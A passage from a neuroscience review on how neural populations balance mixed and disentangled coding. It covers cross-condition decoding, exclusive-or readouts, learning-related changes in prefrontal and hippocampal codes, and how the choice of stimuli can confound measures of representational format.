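In response to the argument for mixing, Bernardi and colleagues reply that one code can support both generalization and exclusive-or. For example, two factors a and b, each +1 or −1, can be encoded as (a, b, ε·ab), where ε sets the strength of the mixing. If ε is zero, the four states form a flat square. As ε grows, two opposite corners rise and the other two sink. The table describes a linear decoder that learns to read out a from states with b = +1 and is tested on states with b = −1. It gives the distance between the test states and the decoder's boundary, which indicates how much noise the decoder can tolerate. It also gives this distance for the best exclusive-or decoder.

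| Strength of mixing, ε | Distance for a, new conditions | Distance for exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

At intermediate strengths, both decoders work if the noise is low enough. The measured codes are in this intermediate range, because they have both above-chance cross-condition accuracy and high shattering dimensionality.

This compromise weakens the 2022 claim about projections. If b is the nuisance, setting the second coordinate to zero leaves (a, ε·ab). A linear decoder can no longer predict b, but a non-linear one can recover it by multiplying the remaining coordinates. To remove b completely, the projection must also delete the third coordinate, which loses the exclusive-or of a and b.

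The degree of mixing may depend on the brain area, species and task. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues analysed more than 14,000 units from 43 cortical regions in mice and concluded that neurons rarely fall into distinct functional groups. By contrast, *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (2026) reports separate neurons for content and context among 3,109 neurons in the amygdala, hippocampus and neighbouring areas of 16 patients.

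### Changes during learning

If a brain learns to separate factors when a task requires it, the way its neurons encode those factors should change with training. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* tracked this change using two sets of colours that signalled the same two contexts. At first, a neuron's context preference with blue and green did not predict its preference with pink and khaki (r = −0.15, not significant). By the end of training, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on the contexts with one set of colours also worked on the other.

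Courellis and colleagues (2024) found a similar change in people, in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*. They recorded single neurons in neurosurgical patients who were learning a task that required them to infer a hidden context. The hippocampus represented the task's variables in a disentangled format only after the patients had learned to make the inference. Ueli Rutishauser, one of the researchers, called this the "first direct demonstration" that the human hippocampus is involved in learning abstract knowledge (Medical Xpress, 2024). In their own post, *The shape of our thoughts*, the researchers say more cautiously that the results suggest an important role. Because the study recorded activity without changing it, the format could be a cause or a consequence of successful inference.

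A newer study of the human hippocampus shows why cross-condition scores need careful interpretation. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026), people chased one of two prey on a screen. The researchers trained a linear decoder to tell whether the person's own position was on the left or the right, then tested it on the positions of the prey. Accuracy was 0.73 for the prey the person chose to chase and 0.32 for the other.

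Both scores differed significantly from chance, and the researchers count both as generalization because reversing the answers turns an accuracy of 0.32 into 0.68. A downstream neuron with fixed weights can't reverse its answers for only one prey, so it would tend to signal "left" when the unchosen prey was on the right. To correct this, it would need to combine position with the identity of the prey, which is another exclusive-or.

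### Codes that change with the choice of stimuli

The apparent format of a code can also depend on which stimuli researchers use. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) demonstrate this in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* with four model neurons that respond to directions around a circle. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if that cosine is negative. The preferred directions are 90° apart, and the whole set can be rotated by any angle.

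Suppose an experimenter tests directions 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The format of the code then depends on where the preferred directions lie:

| Preferred directions | Response to 0° | Response to 90° | Similarity of neighbouring stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | 0.5 |

The similarity is the dot product of the two response vectors. In the first row, each stimulus activates a different neuron. A linear decoder can learn all three ways of dividing the four stimuli into pairs, including the exclusive-or, but its cross-condition accuracy is at chance. In the second row, the four response vectors form a square. Cross-condition accuracy is perfect for the two divisions that separate opposite sides of the square, but a linear decoder can no longer learn the exclusive-or. By the measures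 that Bernardi and colleagues used, the first population is fully mixed and the second is disentangled.

Yet the two populations are equally useful for any task that treats all directions alike. In both, subtracting the responses of neurons with opposite preferences gives the cosine and sine of the stimulus angle relative to the first preferred direction, and a linear decoder can recover the direction exactly from these values. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also show that continued training can make a network's preferred directions drift, so the format might appear to change between recordings from different days even though the function has stayed the same. In this example, testing eight directions 45° apart would remove the ambiguity, because both populations would produce the same set of eight response vectors.
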